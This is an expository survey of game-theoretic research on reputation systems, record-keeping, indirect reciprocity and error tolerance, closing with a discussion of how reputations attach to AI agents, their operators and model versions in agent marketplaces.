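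*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) classes eBay's ratings as first-order, because a buyer learns nothing about how a seller's past customers behaved. Airbnb users can also look up the feedback that someone's past partners received, which is a form of second-order information. Interdependent records are the hardest to check. The facts of a single meeting are enough to verify a second-order entry, but verifying an interdependent entry also requires knowing the partner's standing at the time, which may depend on the standing of that partner's earlier partners, and so on back.

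### Good and Bad records

In *Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (1995), Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proved a folk theorem for large populations with interdependent records and no errors. Clark and colleagues later showed that second-order records are enough, even with rare errors.

In the honesty game, a shared record with one bit per agent is enough. Each agent's record starts Good and turns permanently Bad if the agent deceives a partner that is honest in the same meeting. When two agents meet, they are honest with each other if both records are Good, and otherwise both deceive.

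To show that this is an equilibrium, we can start with two Good agents. Everyone deceives a Bad agent, so a liar loses as much as it would against a fixed partner who sees everything. The condition for honesty is therefore again δ ≥ g/(1 + g), regardless of population size.

When a Good agent meets a Bad one, it knows that its partner will deceive. If it deceives too, it gets 0 instead of −ℓ, and its record stays Good because its partner was not honest. A Bad agent is deceived in every meeting and can't regain a Good record, so honesty would lower its payoff by ℓ with no later benefit.

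Wolitzky's general version of the scheme also turns the victim's record Bad. This may be necessary in other games, because punishing can leave the punisher worse off, so agents need a reason to do it. In the honesty game, deceiving a deceiver is already the best reply, so the victim can keep its Good record.

If records sometimes contain errors and a Bad record is permanent, most long-lived agents will eventually have one. Clark and colleagues therefore let a Bad agent return to Good after a fixed number of meetings in which both sides deceive. If agents are very patient and errors are rare, this number only has to be somewhat larger than g. As errors become rarer and agents live longer, the share of honest actions approaches 100%.

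The scheme also requires both agents to commit to an action before seeing the other's. Suppose a Bad agent sends real data first. Its Good partner would turn Bad for deceiving an honest agent if it replied with junk, so it sends real data back. The Bad agent then gets 1, the same as a Good agent would, so a Bad record no longer lowers its payoff. Clark and colleagues show that when agents can move early like this, strict equilibria with first-order or second-order records allow only one-shot behaviour. Interdependent records solve the problem because they let an agent deceive a Bad partner without harming its own record. An escrow service that releases both files at the same time would also solve it.

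### When punishment looks like deceit

Now suppose the registry keeps a first-order record, which shows only each agent's own actions. Let W be an agent's future loss from one more entry for deceit, measured in the same units as the payoff from one meeting. Because the record omits the partner's action, W can't depend on it.

An agent that meets an honest partner gains g by deceiving and then loses W. It stays honest only if

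W ≥ g.

An agent that meets a deceiver can avoid the bad entry by being honest, but that costs it ℓ. It carries out the punishment only if

W ≤ ℓ.

Both conditions can hold only if g ≤ ℓ, and a strict equilibrium requires g < ℓ. If g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, a bad entry must lower an agent's future payoff by at least 1 to deter lies. But an agent that meets a known deceiver would then rather lose 0.5 by being honest than take a bad entry, so the deceiver goes unpunished.

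If g ≥ ℓ, any agent willing to be honest with an honest partner is also willing to be honest with a deceiver. Each agent therefore treats all its partners alike, whatever their records. An agent's record then has no effect on how others treat it, so the agent may as well deceive. Clark and colleagues conclude that the only strict equilibrium is deceit in every meeting. This holds for every δ and every first-order record, including a complete and accurate list of the agent's past actions.

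A plain data swap does not satisfy ℓ > g. If sending real data lowers the sender's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, an agent gains c by sending junk, whether its partner is honest or not. With payoffs scaled so that mutual honesty gives each agent 1, g and ℓ both equal c/(b − c). For ℓ to exceed g, an honest agent must have something more to lose when its partner deceives it. For example, its own work might be worthless without the partner's half, or the deceiver might use the data against it.

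Equilibria that are not strict can do better. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, sustained cooperation with first-order information by keeping players indifferent between their two actions after every history. This has the same weakness as the indifference-based schemes for two partners. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result also fails if looking up a partner's past costs even a tiny amount. An indifferent agent has no reason to pay for the information, so a registry that charges per query would create this problem.

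### When a deceiver can hurt an honest agent badly

If g is less than ℓ, some values of W satisfy both inequalities, but W can be too high if agents are very patient. Suppose a first-order record turns permanently Bad after any deceit, including deceit meant as punishment. Then W, the value of a Good record, is δ/(1 − δ) times the payoff from one meeting. With g = 1 and ℓ = 2, both inequalities hold only if δ is between 0.5 and about 0.67. At δ = 0.99, W is 99, so an agent would much rather let a deceiver exploit it than lose its Good record by punishing the deceiver.

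Wolitzky explains that Takahashi solved this problem with Ellison's threads. Splitting the agents' meetings into 50 threads lowers the discount factor within each thread to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and lowers W to about 1.5.

Errors make this harder, because an agent that punishes a Bad partner damages its own record and can then be punished too. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, describe how such punishments can spread. To deter a lie that gains g, a bad entry must turn at least g of the agent's later meetings from mutual honesty into mutual deceit. Each of those meetings adds a bad entry to a partner's record, which leads to at least g more. If g = 0.5, one false entry can lead to as few as about one further entry in total, but if g is 1 or more, bad entries keep spreading.

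Agents that stay honest with everyone can stop the snowballing. Suppose agents permanently lose their standing at six bad entries. Those with up to four are honest with partners in good standing and deceive the rest, while those with five are honest even with known deceivers. An agent with five entries has more to lose from another than an agent with a clean record, which may leave the population before it reaches six. For the agent with five, W exceeds ℓ, so it accepts being exploited and gets a sixth entry only by error. Fewer agents then lose their standing, so the others meet fewer deceivers and have to punish less often.

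The population can't contain too many of these unconditionally honest agents, because deceivers live off them. Let S be their share of the population and R the share of agents that are honest only with partners that will be honest in return. A permanent deceiver gets 1 + g from each unconditionally honest partner and 0 from everyone else, so deceit pays unless S(1 + g) < 1. Clark and colleagues also show that incentives and a stable mix of records together require

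R + S(ℓ − g) > g.

If g is 1 or more, this can't hold with S = 0, since R is at most 1. The best case has S close to 1/(1 + g) and R making up the rest. The left side is then ℓ/(1 + g), so ℓ has to exceed g + g².

With rare errors, first-order records can therefore sustain nearly complete honesty if g < ℓ and either g < 1 or ℓ > g + g². Otherwise, all agents deceive. This result applies to strict equilibria in which no two partners could both gain by agreeing to switch to other actions that each would then want to carry out. The table shows where patient agents can be honest in nearly every meeting.

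| g | ℓ | Second-order record | First-order, no errors | First-order, rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 1.5 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The comparison between g and ℓ also assumes that agents can't delete entries. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds that if they can, the condition reverses, and cooperation is possible when g is greater than ℓ but impossible when g is less than ℓ.

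### More context can make a record worse

Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study infinitely patient agents that each see a small random sample of their partner's earlier meetings. A few agents in the population are committed to fixed strategies. If the sample shows only the partner's own actions, the result again depends on whether g is less than ℓ. When it is, and agents see at least two past actions, full cooperation is possible. Agents are honest after seeing no deceit, deceive after seeing two or more cases, and sometimes deceive after seeing exactly one.

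In many disputes, an outsider can see that a deal went wrong but can't tell whose fault it was. Heller and Mohlin show that a record of such disputes can sustain cooperation only if g < (1 + ℓ)/2, where g is what an agent gains by deceiving an honest partner. An honest agent loses 1 + ℓ when a partner deceives it, so to deter a lie, each dispute must lead on average to at least g/(1 + ℓ) later deceits against the liar. But the dispute also appears on the victim's record, so the victim is deceived just as often, and each dispute leads to at least 2g/(1 + ℓ) new ones. If that number is more than one, disputes multiply until nearly everyone deceives.

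The same limit applies even when agents see exactly what both sides did. Above that limit, agents have to punish so readily that most deceit against honest partners comes from ordinary agents reacting to something in their partner's sample, and little comes from committed deceivers. An agent seen deceiving another deceiver is then more likely to deceive again than one seen deceiving an honest partner, so observers punish the wrong agents.

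The problem disappears if the record shows how an agent treated honest partners but leaves out how it treated deceivers. Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation is then possible for all values of g and ℓ that the honesty game allows. The Good/Bad scheme uses the same rule.

### Refusing the deal

First-order records fail because an agent in the honesty game can punish only by deceiving. Suppose instead that either agent can decline the deal, which gives both a payoff e between 0 and 1. Agents in good standing are honest with each other and refuse to deal with agents who have lost it. An agent loses good standing by deceiving, but not by refusing.

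Nobody is tempted to refuse an honest partner, since e is less than 1. The record therefore doesn't have to show whether a refusal was justified, and the condition W ≤ ℓ drops out. An agent that deceives gets 1 + g once and e from then on, so honesty is the better choice if

δ ≥ g/(1 + g − e).

With g = 1 and e = 0.2, agents need a δ of about 0.56. A more attractive alternative to dealing makes exclusion a weaker threat, but ℓ no longer matters. Clark and colleagues prove that with this option, first-order records can sustain nearly complete cooperation among long-lived agents when errors are rare. They connect the result to a debate about whether people enforce norms by actively punishing cheats or mostly by avoiding them. The theorem supports the avoidance view to the extent that avoidance is much harder than punishment to mistake for cheating.

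Most purchases by AI agents already allow refusal. Under x402, a buyer that dislikes the seller's record can simply not pay the quoted price.

However, the registry should treat a refusal as harmless only if it comes before payment, because a seller that takes the payment and then declines to deliver has cheated. The registry should also avoid ranking agents by the share of requests they accept. Otherwise, an agent that turned away a known cheat would again damage its own record.

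### How long to remember, and in how much detail

Records usually have a time limit. In a survey of 113 countries with credit bureaus, 90% limited how long lenders can see bad entries (cited in Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018, *Community Enforcement of Trust*). Amazon's summary of a seller's performance covers 12 months. Bhaskar and Thomas show that with such limits, buyers or lenders can have too much information.

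The model's main example is lending, but it also covers sellers that can cheat. A buyer gets 1 from an honest sale, −ℓ if the seller cheats and 0 if it doesn't buy. The seller gets 1 from an honest sale and 1 + g if it cheats. Take g = 1, ℓ = 1.5 and δ = 0.99, and suppose honest sellers fail by accident 2% of the time. Missing one future sale is not quite enough to deter cheating, because that sale is worth slightly less than the extra 1 the seller gains by cheating now. Missing two is enough, so let the registry keep each failure for two periods and buyers avoid any seller with a failure on its record.

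This fails if buyers can see the dates. A seller whose only failure was two periods ago has the same reasons to deliver as a seller with a clean record, because the entry will expire before its next sale. Buyers therefore gain by trading with it. But if they do, a seller that cheats misses only one sale, so sellers start cheating. Longer records fail in the same way, one period at a time. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that with detailed records of any fixed length, no honest trade survives in an equilibrium that is robust to small private variations in payoffs.

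Now suppose buyers see only a flag showing that the seller failed at some point in the last two periods. Half of the flagged sellers have one period of exclusion left and would deliver. The other half have just failed and would cheat, because another failure would extend their exclusion by only one period. A buyer that trades with a flagged seller has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so it doesn't trade. About 96% of sellers are in good standing at any time.

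A longer flag isn't necessarily safer. If it lasted five periods, four fifths of flagged sellers would deliver, and buyers would want to trade with them. By Bhaskar and Thomas's formulas, the flag would have to last about 560 periods for buyers to always stay away again, and at that length more than 90% of sellers would be flagged.

When buyers are too tempted to trade with flagged sellers, a better solution is for some buyers to trade with them at random. Flagged sellers that cheat must then restart their exclusion, so sellers that cheated recently make up more of the flagged group and trading with it becomes less attractive. Unlike belief-free equilibria, this equilibrium survives small private variations in payoffs.

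The flag works only if buyers can't find out when the failure happened. They could learn the date from a public log that timestamps every entry, or by saving a copy of the registry each day. Software agents could do either more easily than people.

*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies an even smaller record: one bit that only the agent's next partner sees. Each agent has two meetings, first as a newcomer facing an older agent and then as an older agent facing a newcomer. A newcomer that deceives an honest partner carries a stigma into its second meeting. The record is therefore second-order, like the Good/Bad record. A share π of agents is committed to being honest with anyone who has no stigma. The rest respond to incentives, always deceive in their last meeting, and have private values of ℓ between 0 and 1.

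If π is at least one half, there is an equilibrium in which all responsive newcomers are honest with partners that have no stigma. If π is at most g/(1 + g), there is also one in which none of them are. Both equilibria exist when g = 2 and π = 0.6. Responsive newcomers then move towards honesty if they expect more than about 24% of responsive newcomers to be honest, and towards deceit if they expect fewer. At π = 0.55, the threshold is about 45%. A larger share of committed honest agents makes the honest equilibrium easier to reach but does not guarantee it.

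Forgiveness is riskier here than in Bhaskar and Thomas's market. In their market, a seller has already missed sales by the time its flag expires, but here an agent with one meeting left escapes punishment entirely if its stigma is erased before that meeting. With g = 2 and π = 0.6, the fully honest equilibrium disappears if the system erases more than about 11% of stigmas before the second meeting.

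## How much error a reputation can bear

The shared records described so far sustain nearly full honesty only if errors are rare. In practice, files get corrupted, servers time out, and two programs may read the same request differently. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) calculates how much honesty a large population can keep when many honest deals fail.

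### Failures on a shared record

In the model, a deal between two honest agents succeeds with probability p, and a deal in which either agent deceives always fails. Each agent's record lists the outcome of every past deal, and its next partner can read the whole record. A success proves that both agents were honest, but a failure doesn't show whether anyone lied. After each meeting, an agent leaves the population with probability 1 − δ, and a newcomer with an empty record takes its place.

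Fudenberg and Wolitzky consider only coordination-proof equilibria, as Clark and colleagues did for first-order records. In these equilibria, two matched agents never deceive each other if both would gain by agreeing to be honest and would then want to keep the agreement. This leaves two kinds of agent: those in good standing, which are honest with one another, and outcasts, which deceive everyone and which everyone deceives.

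Such a population does best with a tolerant version of contagion. When an agent in good standing fails, a random number on the record determines whether the agent becomes an outcast, and outcasts never recover. Fudenberg and Wolitzky suggest that this number could represent whether a failure turns into a dispute that others remember. Deals with outcasts always fail, so an agent can lose its standing just by meeting one.

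Let m be the share of agents in good standing. An agent that deceives gains g and raises the probability of failure by p. To deter it, each failure must lower its future payoff by g/p on average. An agent in good standing earns m per meeting, because a share m of its partners are in good standing too, and its deals fail with probability 1 − pm. Good standing is therefore worth

V = m − (1 − pm)g/p.

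V must also equal m². Newcomers start in good standing and can expect the population's average payoff over their lifetimes, and that average is the share of meetings in which both agents are in good standing. Solving for m gives the largest possible share,

m = (1 + g)/2 + √(((1 + g)/2)² − g/p),

and the population's average payoff is its square. Any honesty at all requires g to be below 1 and

p ≥ 4g/(1 + g)².

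For g = 0.5, honest deals must succeed at least 88.9% of the time. The table compares the best average payoff among strangers with two alternatives. In one, strangers can refuse a deal, which gives both agents 0 and doesn't count as a failure. In the other, each agent has a single fixed partner.

| Success rate of honest deals, p | Strangers | Strangers who can refuse | Fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
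| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The strangers' payoff is still 0.56 at the threshold and drops straight to zero below it. This happens because every outcast causes failures for others, and below the threshold newcomers can't replace the agents that lose their standing. As in a fixed pair, extra patience doesn't help once δ exceeds a minimum, about 0.37 at p = 0.95.

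Fixed partners get a payoff of 1 − g(1 − p)/p, which is the earlier ceiling for two partners who share a flag when the check catches every lie. An accident between fixed partners harms only that pair. Among strangers, it can also turn later partners into outcasts, so strangers' payoff falls faster as p falls or g rises. Refusing to deal with outcasts stops this spread, and strangers then get the square of what fixed partners get. The remaining loss comes from meetings where no deal takes place because at least one agent is an outcast.

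Strangers could sometimes do as well as fixed partners without refusing anyone. They would deceive each other only when both were outcasts. Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that this works if g is small enough, but it isn't coordination-proof, because two outcasts who met would both gain by being honest. If outcasts did this routinely, losing one's standing would no longer be a punishment.

Reputation can tolerate much less error when the temptation to cheat, g, is larger. With g = 0.2, strangers can sustain some honesty even if 44% of honest deals fail, but with g = 0.8 the limit is only about 1.2%.

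In this model, dealing with strangers makes sense only if it offers something that a fixed partner can't, such as access to specialists. At p = 0.9 and g = 0.5, an honest deal with a stranger would have to be worth 36% more than one with a fixed partner. At g = 0.2, 4% would be enough. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that large communities are best suited to low-stakes dealings. This relies on the standard assumption that larger deals increase the gain from deceit faster than the value of honesty, although they know of no direct evidence for it.

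### When each agent forms its own opinion

The agents in that model all read the same record, so they never disagree about who is in good standing. Evolutionary theorists have studied what happens without a shared record in work on indirect reciprocity, where agents help those who have helped others. In each round one agent, the donor, can give up c so that another agent, the recipient, gains b. Here the donor is honest if it helps and deceives if it doesn't. The studies below mostly use b/c = 5. With that ratio, a meeting in which both agents act as donors is the honesty game with g = ℓ = 0.25.

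In the simplest scheme, image scoring, an agent's reputation improves whenever it is honest and worsens whenever it deceives. The usual weakness of such a first-order record is that punishing a deceiver harms the punisher's own reputation.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all the norms that label agents Good or Bad for a better one. Each norm combines a rule for judging donors with a rule for acting, which gives 4,096 possible combinations. Eight of these, now known as the leading eight, keep a population honest and resist invasion by deceivers. Under all eight, an agent that is honest with a Good agent is labelled Good, an agent that deceives a Good agent is labelled Bad, and a Good agent that deceives a Bad agent stays Good. The eight differ in the labels they assign to a Good agent that is honest with a Bad agent, and to Bad agents that deal with each other.

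Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees on the labels. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since shown exactly which norms are stable when labels are public and errors occur. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) instead lets each agent keep its own labels and shows that most of the leading eight then fail.

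*Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, describes the simulations in detail. Each agent had a 90% chance of seeing any given meeting between others, and each observer independently mistook honesty for deceit, or the reverse, 5% of the time. In one simulation, 30 agents followed a leading-eight norm, 30 were always honest and 30 always deceived. In another, 50 agents could switch between these three strategies and tended to copy agents with higher payoffs.

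| Norm | Followers' view of each other: share Good | Followers' view of constant deceivers: share Good | How often the norm was used when agents could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (unnamed) | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| Consistent Standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| Simple Standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 (unnamed) | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 (unnamed) | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Stern Judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
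| Staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| Judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Judging survived half the time, but its followers considered everyone Bad and always deceived. Consistent Standing did best, but even where it was common, agents were rarely honest in more than about 65% of meetings. A norm that differs from it in a single judgement can also invade it at some values of b/c. The four norms from Simple Standing to Stern Judging almost disappeared because they give a Good label to a Bad agent that deceives another Bad agent, which lets deceivers regain Good labels by deceiving each other.

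A single mistake can spread through the population. Suppose agent A wrongly believes that C is Bad and deceives C, as the norm requires. Observers who consider C Good then consider A Bad, and some of them will deceive A. Anyone who still considers A Good will then consider those deceivers Bad. Under four of the norms, including Stern Judging and Staying, one mistake can eventually split the population into two camps that each consider the other Bad, even though everyone follows the same norm.

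The mathematics is simplest for Stern Judging, which approves of a donor if it is honest with a Good recipient or deceives a Bad one. The donor acts on its own opinion of the recipient, and the observer judges by a different one. So apart from errors, the donor looks Good exactly when the two agree about the recipient. Let x be the probability that one agent considers another Good, let ε be the error rate, and suppose that agents form their opinions independently. Then

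x = (1 − ε)[x² + (1 − x)²] + ε[2x(1 − x)].

If ε is zero, x = 1 is a solution and everyone can remain Good. For any positive ε below one half, the only solution is x = 1/2. Even a one-in-a-billion error rate would eventually make opinions as random as coin tosses, though it might take a very long time. According to *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), Uchida and Sasaki showed that this happens whatever mix of strategies the population contains. Once opinions are random, deceivers are treated as well as everyone else, so honesty brings no advantage.

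### Repairing private opinions

Forgiveness preserved most of the value of honesty when two partners shared a flag, but it helps less when opinions are private. According to Schmid, every leading-eight norm performs worse when agents sometimes overlook a bad act in judging others, because each lenient judgment creates a new disagreement. Being honest with some Bad agents while still labeling them Bad occasionally helps a little, but not enough.

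Finer scores work better. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, had agents score each other from −5 to 5, adding or subtracting one point after each observation. Agents with a score of at least 0 counted as Good. One mistake then rarely changed a label. At an error rate of 10%, populations with L1, Consistent Standing or Staying available were honest in more than 80% of meetings. The four norms that let deceivers clear their names by cheating each other still failed. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a norm for private opinions must never reward a Bad agent for deceiving another Bad agent. (Clark and colleagues' scheme for restoring Bad agents does so, but it relies on a shared record.)

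A wider scale protects honest agents from mistakes, but it also protects deceivers. An agent with a score of 5 can deceive six Good partners in a row before it counts as Bad. In the simulations, a medium-sized scale worked best. However, the simulated agents could only follow the norm, always be honest or always deceive. A cleverer agent could alternate between honesty and deceit towards Good partners. Without errors, its score would move between 5 and 4, and it would never lose its Good label.

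Another remedy is to look at more than one meeting before forming an opinion. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, call their version "look twice, forgive once". An observer checks two of an agent's past actions and considers the agent Good if at least one of them was good. Suppose we apply this rule to Stern Judging, with the paper's error rates of 2% in acting and 2% in judging. If agents start with random opinions, so that x = 1/2, the chance of two bad impressions is a quarter and x rises to 0.75. Agents then agree more often, which raises x to 0.85, then 0.93, and eventually 0.998. In the paper's own model, the population reaches a cooperation rate of over 99.8%, presumably counting what agents intended, since 2% of intended honest acts fail.

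An observer who sees two actions has to tolerate one bad one, because requiring both to be good gives a worse result than observing a single action. Under Stern Judging, a small number of tolerant agents still can't take over a population of deceivers, so honesty has to be fairly common at the start.

A tolerant rule can also reward occasional lies. Under image scoring with two observations, b = 5, c = 1 and no errors, an agent that is always honest gets 5 − 1 = 4. An agent that deceives one partner in ten at random gets 4.95 − 0.9 = 4.05, because observers see two lies only 1% of the time. Michel-Mata and colleagues find that such agents can invade a population that uses only the tolerant rule, but that a mixture of tolerant and strict observers can keep them out.

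Agents can also talk until they agree. Suppose that, with probability s, the donor and the observer share an opinion of the recipient because they got it from the same source. With a 5% error rate under Stern Judging, the share of agents considered Good rises from 50% at s = 0 to 64% at s = 0.25, 81% at s = 0.5 and 95% at s = 1. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin have calculated how much gossip a population needs to agree well enough to sustain cooperation, according to Penn Today.

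A public institution that assigns every label corresponds to s = 1. It doesn't have to be more accurate than its members. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (2024) describes a classic model in which a single observer judges each meeting and everyone adopts its opinion. All agents then share the observer's mistakes, so they still agree on which punishments are justified, but they also all depend on one judge.

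Agents may do better to ignore outside opinions that are too unreliable. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites simulations in which players do so, and reports the same result for its own model. Agents that rely only on their own experience can police each other only in pairs, which deters little in a large population.

*Reputation or personal experience?*, a post by the developers of a more recent model, describes a rule that uses both kinds of information. An agent deceives a partner only if the partner has a bad reputation and has deceived that agent before. In their simulations, this rule sustained cooperation despite substantial errors in both actions and judgements. It seems much less suitable for strangers. If having no experience of a partner counts as having no bad experience, a deceiver can cheat every agent once,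 however bad its reputation.

### Reputation as a belief about type

A reputation can also be a belief about what kind of agent someone is. Earlier sections covered agents committed to deceit. Now suppose there is a small chance that a seller is committed to honesty. A responsive seller can then gain by acting like a committed one.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed how much this is worth. In the earlier market, a buyer chooses an expensive or a cheap product, and the seller may secretly put in low effort. Suppose the seller stays in the market for a long time, each buyer comes once, and buyers see what the seller did in every earlier sale. With the same payoffs as before, a buyer chooses the expensive product if it thinks the seller is more likely than not to be honest.

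Suppose buyers initially think there is a 1% chance that the seller is committed to honesty, and a responsive seller decides to be honest every time. A buyer chooses the cheap product only if it thinks honesty is at most 50% likely. When the seller is then honest, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it is committed. Six doublings raise 1% to 64%, and from then on buyers choose the expensive product whatever they think a responsive seller would do. The seller therefore makes at most six cheap sales. If a cheap sale pays nothing and an expensive sale pays 2, the seller's value at δ = 0.99 is at least 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88.

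This lower bound holds in every equilibrium, whereas a folk theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. A small chance that the seller is committed to honesty can therefore help a market avoid the bad equilibria. The argument requires buyers to observe the seller's effort even when they choose the cheap product, because the seller would have no way to show its honesty if they stopped buying altogether.

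Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to noisy signals in 1992. *Simple Bounds on the Value of a Reputation* (Gossner, 2011) gave a way to calculate how long the seller may have to wait. The calculation compares how surprising the signals are with how unlikely buyers first thought it was that the seller was committed. If a check flags 90% of lies and 2% of honest sales, an honest seller can expect at most about nine low-priced sales. If it flags 30% of lies and 10% of honest sales, the limit is about 125. At δ = 0.99, most of the seller's value could be gone by then.

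Buyers may learn even more slowly if they mainly watch each other. In Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), buyers see what earlier buyers chose and get a private signal of the seller's current action. They may also see the seller's last few actions, but not its full history. A seller with two possible actions can be sure of the full value of a reputation for honesty only if some signals are almost conclusive. Otherwise buyers may learn so slowly that the seller gains nothing from its reputation, however patient it is. A count of past purchases is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what the seller delivered.

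Honesty can also mean keeping one's word, whatever one promised. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies a long-lived player that announces its actions in advance. An honest type always does what it announced, while an opportunistic type may not. For example, a data seller could promise either today's prices or last week's and keep either promise. The seller can secure a high payoff by keeping its promises if buyers are unsure which actions it can currently take. Without that uncertainty, its payoff may be low.

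The uncertainty matters because it affects how buyers interpret a promise. If a seller sometimes has only today's prices to offer, honest sellers will sometimes promise them, so buyers can't easily dismiss such a promise. If buyers instead expected honest sellers to promise only last week's prices, they could take a promise of today's prices as a sign of dishonesty.

### Why such reputations fade

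A reputation based on beliefs doesn't last forever if signals are noisy. Suppose buyers are 99% sure that a seller is committed to honesty, and expect an uncommitted seller to cheat every time. With the accurate check, one flag lowers their confidence to 69%, but they still choose the expensive product. One clean sale then raises it to 96%. The seller can apparently cheat now and then and lose almost nothing, so a responsive seller will be tempted to cheat.

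Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that if the seller is responsive, the probability that buyers assign to its being committed converges to zero over time in every equilibrium. The theorem assumes that any signal can follow any action, that the signals eventually reveal how often the seller is honest, and that honesty is not the seller's best choice in a single sale.

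To see why, suppose buyers never learned whether the seller was committed or responsive. After so many signals, they could still be unsure only if they expected a responsive seller to be as honest as a committed one. They would then attribute every flag to error and keep buying the expensive product. But a responsive seller would exploit this by cheating, and buyers would learn from the flags that it was not committed.

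This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which applies to the seller's total payoff from the start. A patient seller can collect nearly the full value of its reputation before the reputation fades. Honesty may continue afterwards, but buyers then need to make future purchases depend on the flags, as two partners with a public flag do, because believing that the seller is a good type is no longer enough to keep it honest.

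A reputation of this kind lasts only if buyers always have some reason to doubt the seller's type. They might have one if the type occasionally changes without their noticing, for example when the business gets a new owner or the agent moves to a new model. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) shows that such occasional changes let a patient seller secure nearly the full value of a reputation, whatever has happened before.

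Suppose that before each sale there is a 0.1% chance that the seller is replaced without buyers seeing it, and that 1% of replacements are committed to honesty. However badly the seller has behaved, buyers must then think there is at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that it is now committed to honesty. If they see its actions accurately, about 16 honest sales in a row are enough to regain their trust. A seller that has used up its reputation therefore has a reason to rebuild it. If buyers could see each replacement, they would judge the new seller afresh.

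A rating system can preserve buyers' doubt about a seller by hiding some of the past. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems*, considers a central system that receives every signal but shows buyers only one of a limited number of ratings. If the system is well designed and there is some initial chance that the seller is committed, there is an equilibrium in which a patient seller gets nearly the full value of its reputation after every history. Like Bhaskar and Thomas's undated flag, the scheme could fail if buyers saved old ratings.

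## Identity: what a reputation is attached to

Every record, rating and belief described so far is about a player. In the theorems, a player is a single lasting decision-maker that chooses the actions, collects the payoffs, and is still there when a bad record lowers those payoffs. A human trader usually fits this description. With an AI agent, several parties may share these roles: a developer trains the model, an operator writes the instructions and supplies the tools, and a company keeps the money. The running program that tells a lie may shut down when its task ends.

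Operators can also change an agent in ways nobody can change a person. They can replace its model or rewrite its instructions overnight, and the record then describes an agent that no longer exists. They can also copy it. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.99 normally has one meeting per period, so its good record is worth 99 honest meetings. With g = 1, a single lie isn't worth losing that record. But if the operator runs 100 copies under the same name, and they all lie before the first complaint appears, the operator gains 100 and loses only 99.

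An operator can also sell an agent together with its name, which isn't always harmful. In a model by Tadelis, cited in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), the chance to sell a good name privately keeps owners honest until they leave the market. But *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) shows that such sales postpone the reward for good conduct until the owner retires. Because owners discount later payoffs, this delay makes the market less attractive to enter.

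### Whom a bad record hurts

Suppose the operator decides how an agent behaves, and a lie on the agent's own record costs it all later honest trade. Let r be the probability that the record still applies to the operator at its next meeting. Let s be the weight of one lie in the record, which is 1 if the record covers only this agent and less if many operators share it. The operator is honest if

g ≤ sδr/(1 − δr).

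If r and s are both 1, this is the usual condition δ ≥ g/(1 + g). Otherwise, we can calculate an effective discount factor, the δ that would deter the same lies if the record were permanent and unshared. Here are some examples for an operator with δ = 0.99.

| Record attached to | r | s | Largest g deterred | Effective δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance that runs for five meetings on average | 0.8 | 1 | 3.8 | 0.79 |
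| Instance that the operator can replace at will | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model version that 1,000 operators share for about 1,000 meetings each | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Operator with a permanent name | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |

Keeping one record for the whole model version does little to deter operators from lying, and one operator's lie hurts the reputation of the 999 others using that version. Buyers can still learn from the record how the model tends to behave. The record also puts pressure on the developer, the only party that can retrain every copy.

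Attaching the record to the operator or legal owner means that a bad reputation hurts whoever keeps the proceeds. If an owner has 100 agents and partners judge the owner by the agents' average conduct, one lie moves that average only a hundredth as much as it would move a single agent's record, but it affects the trade of all 100 agents. The two effects cancel, so the effective δ is again 0.99. The main advantage of using the legal owner is that setting up a new company is harder than opening a new account, though a determined fraudster may do it anyway. No choice of unit deters an attacker who hijacks someone else's agent, because the punishment falls on the victim.

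### What cheap names cost

The second row of the table shows the basic problem. If an operator can replace a name at will, no punishment can make a record worth less than a newcomer's, because the operator will drop the name and come back as a newcomer, which is called whitewashing.

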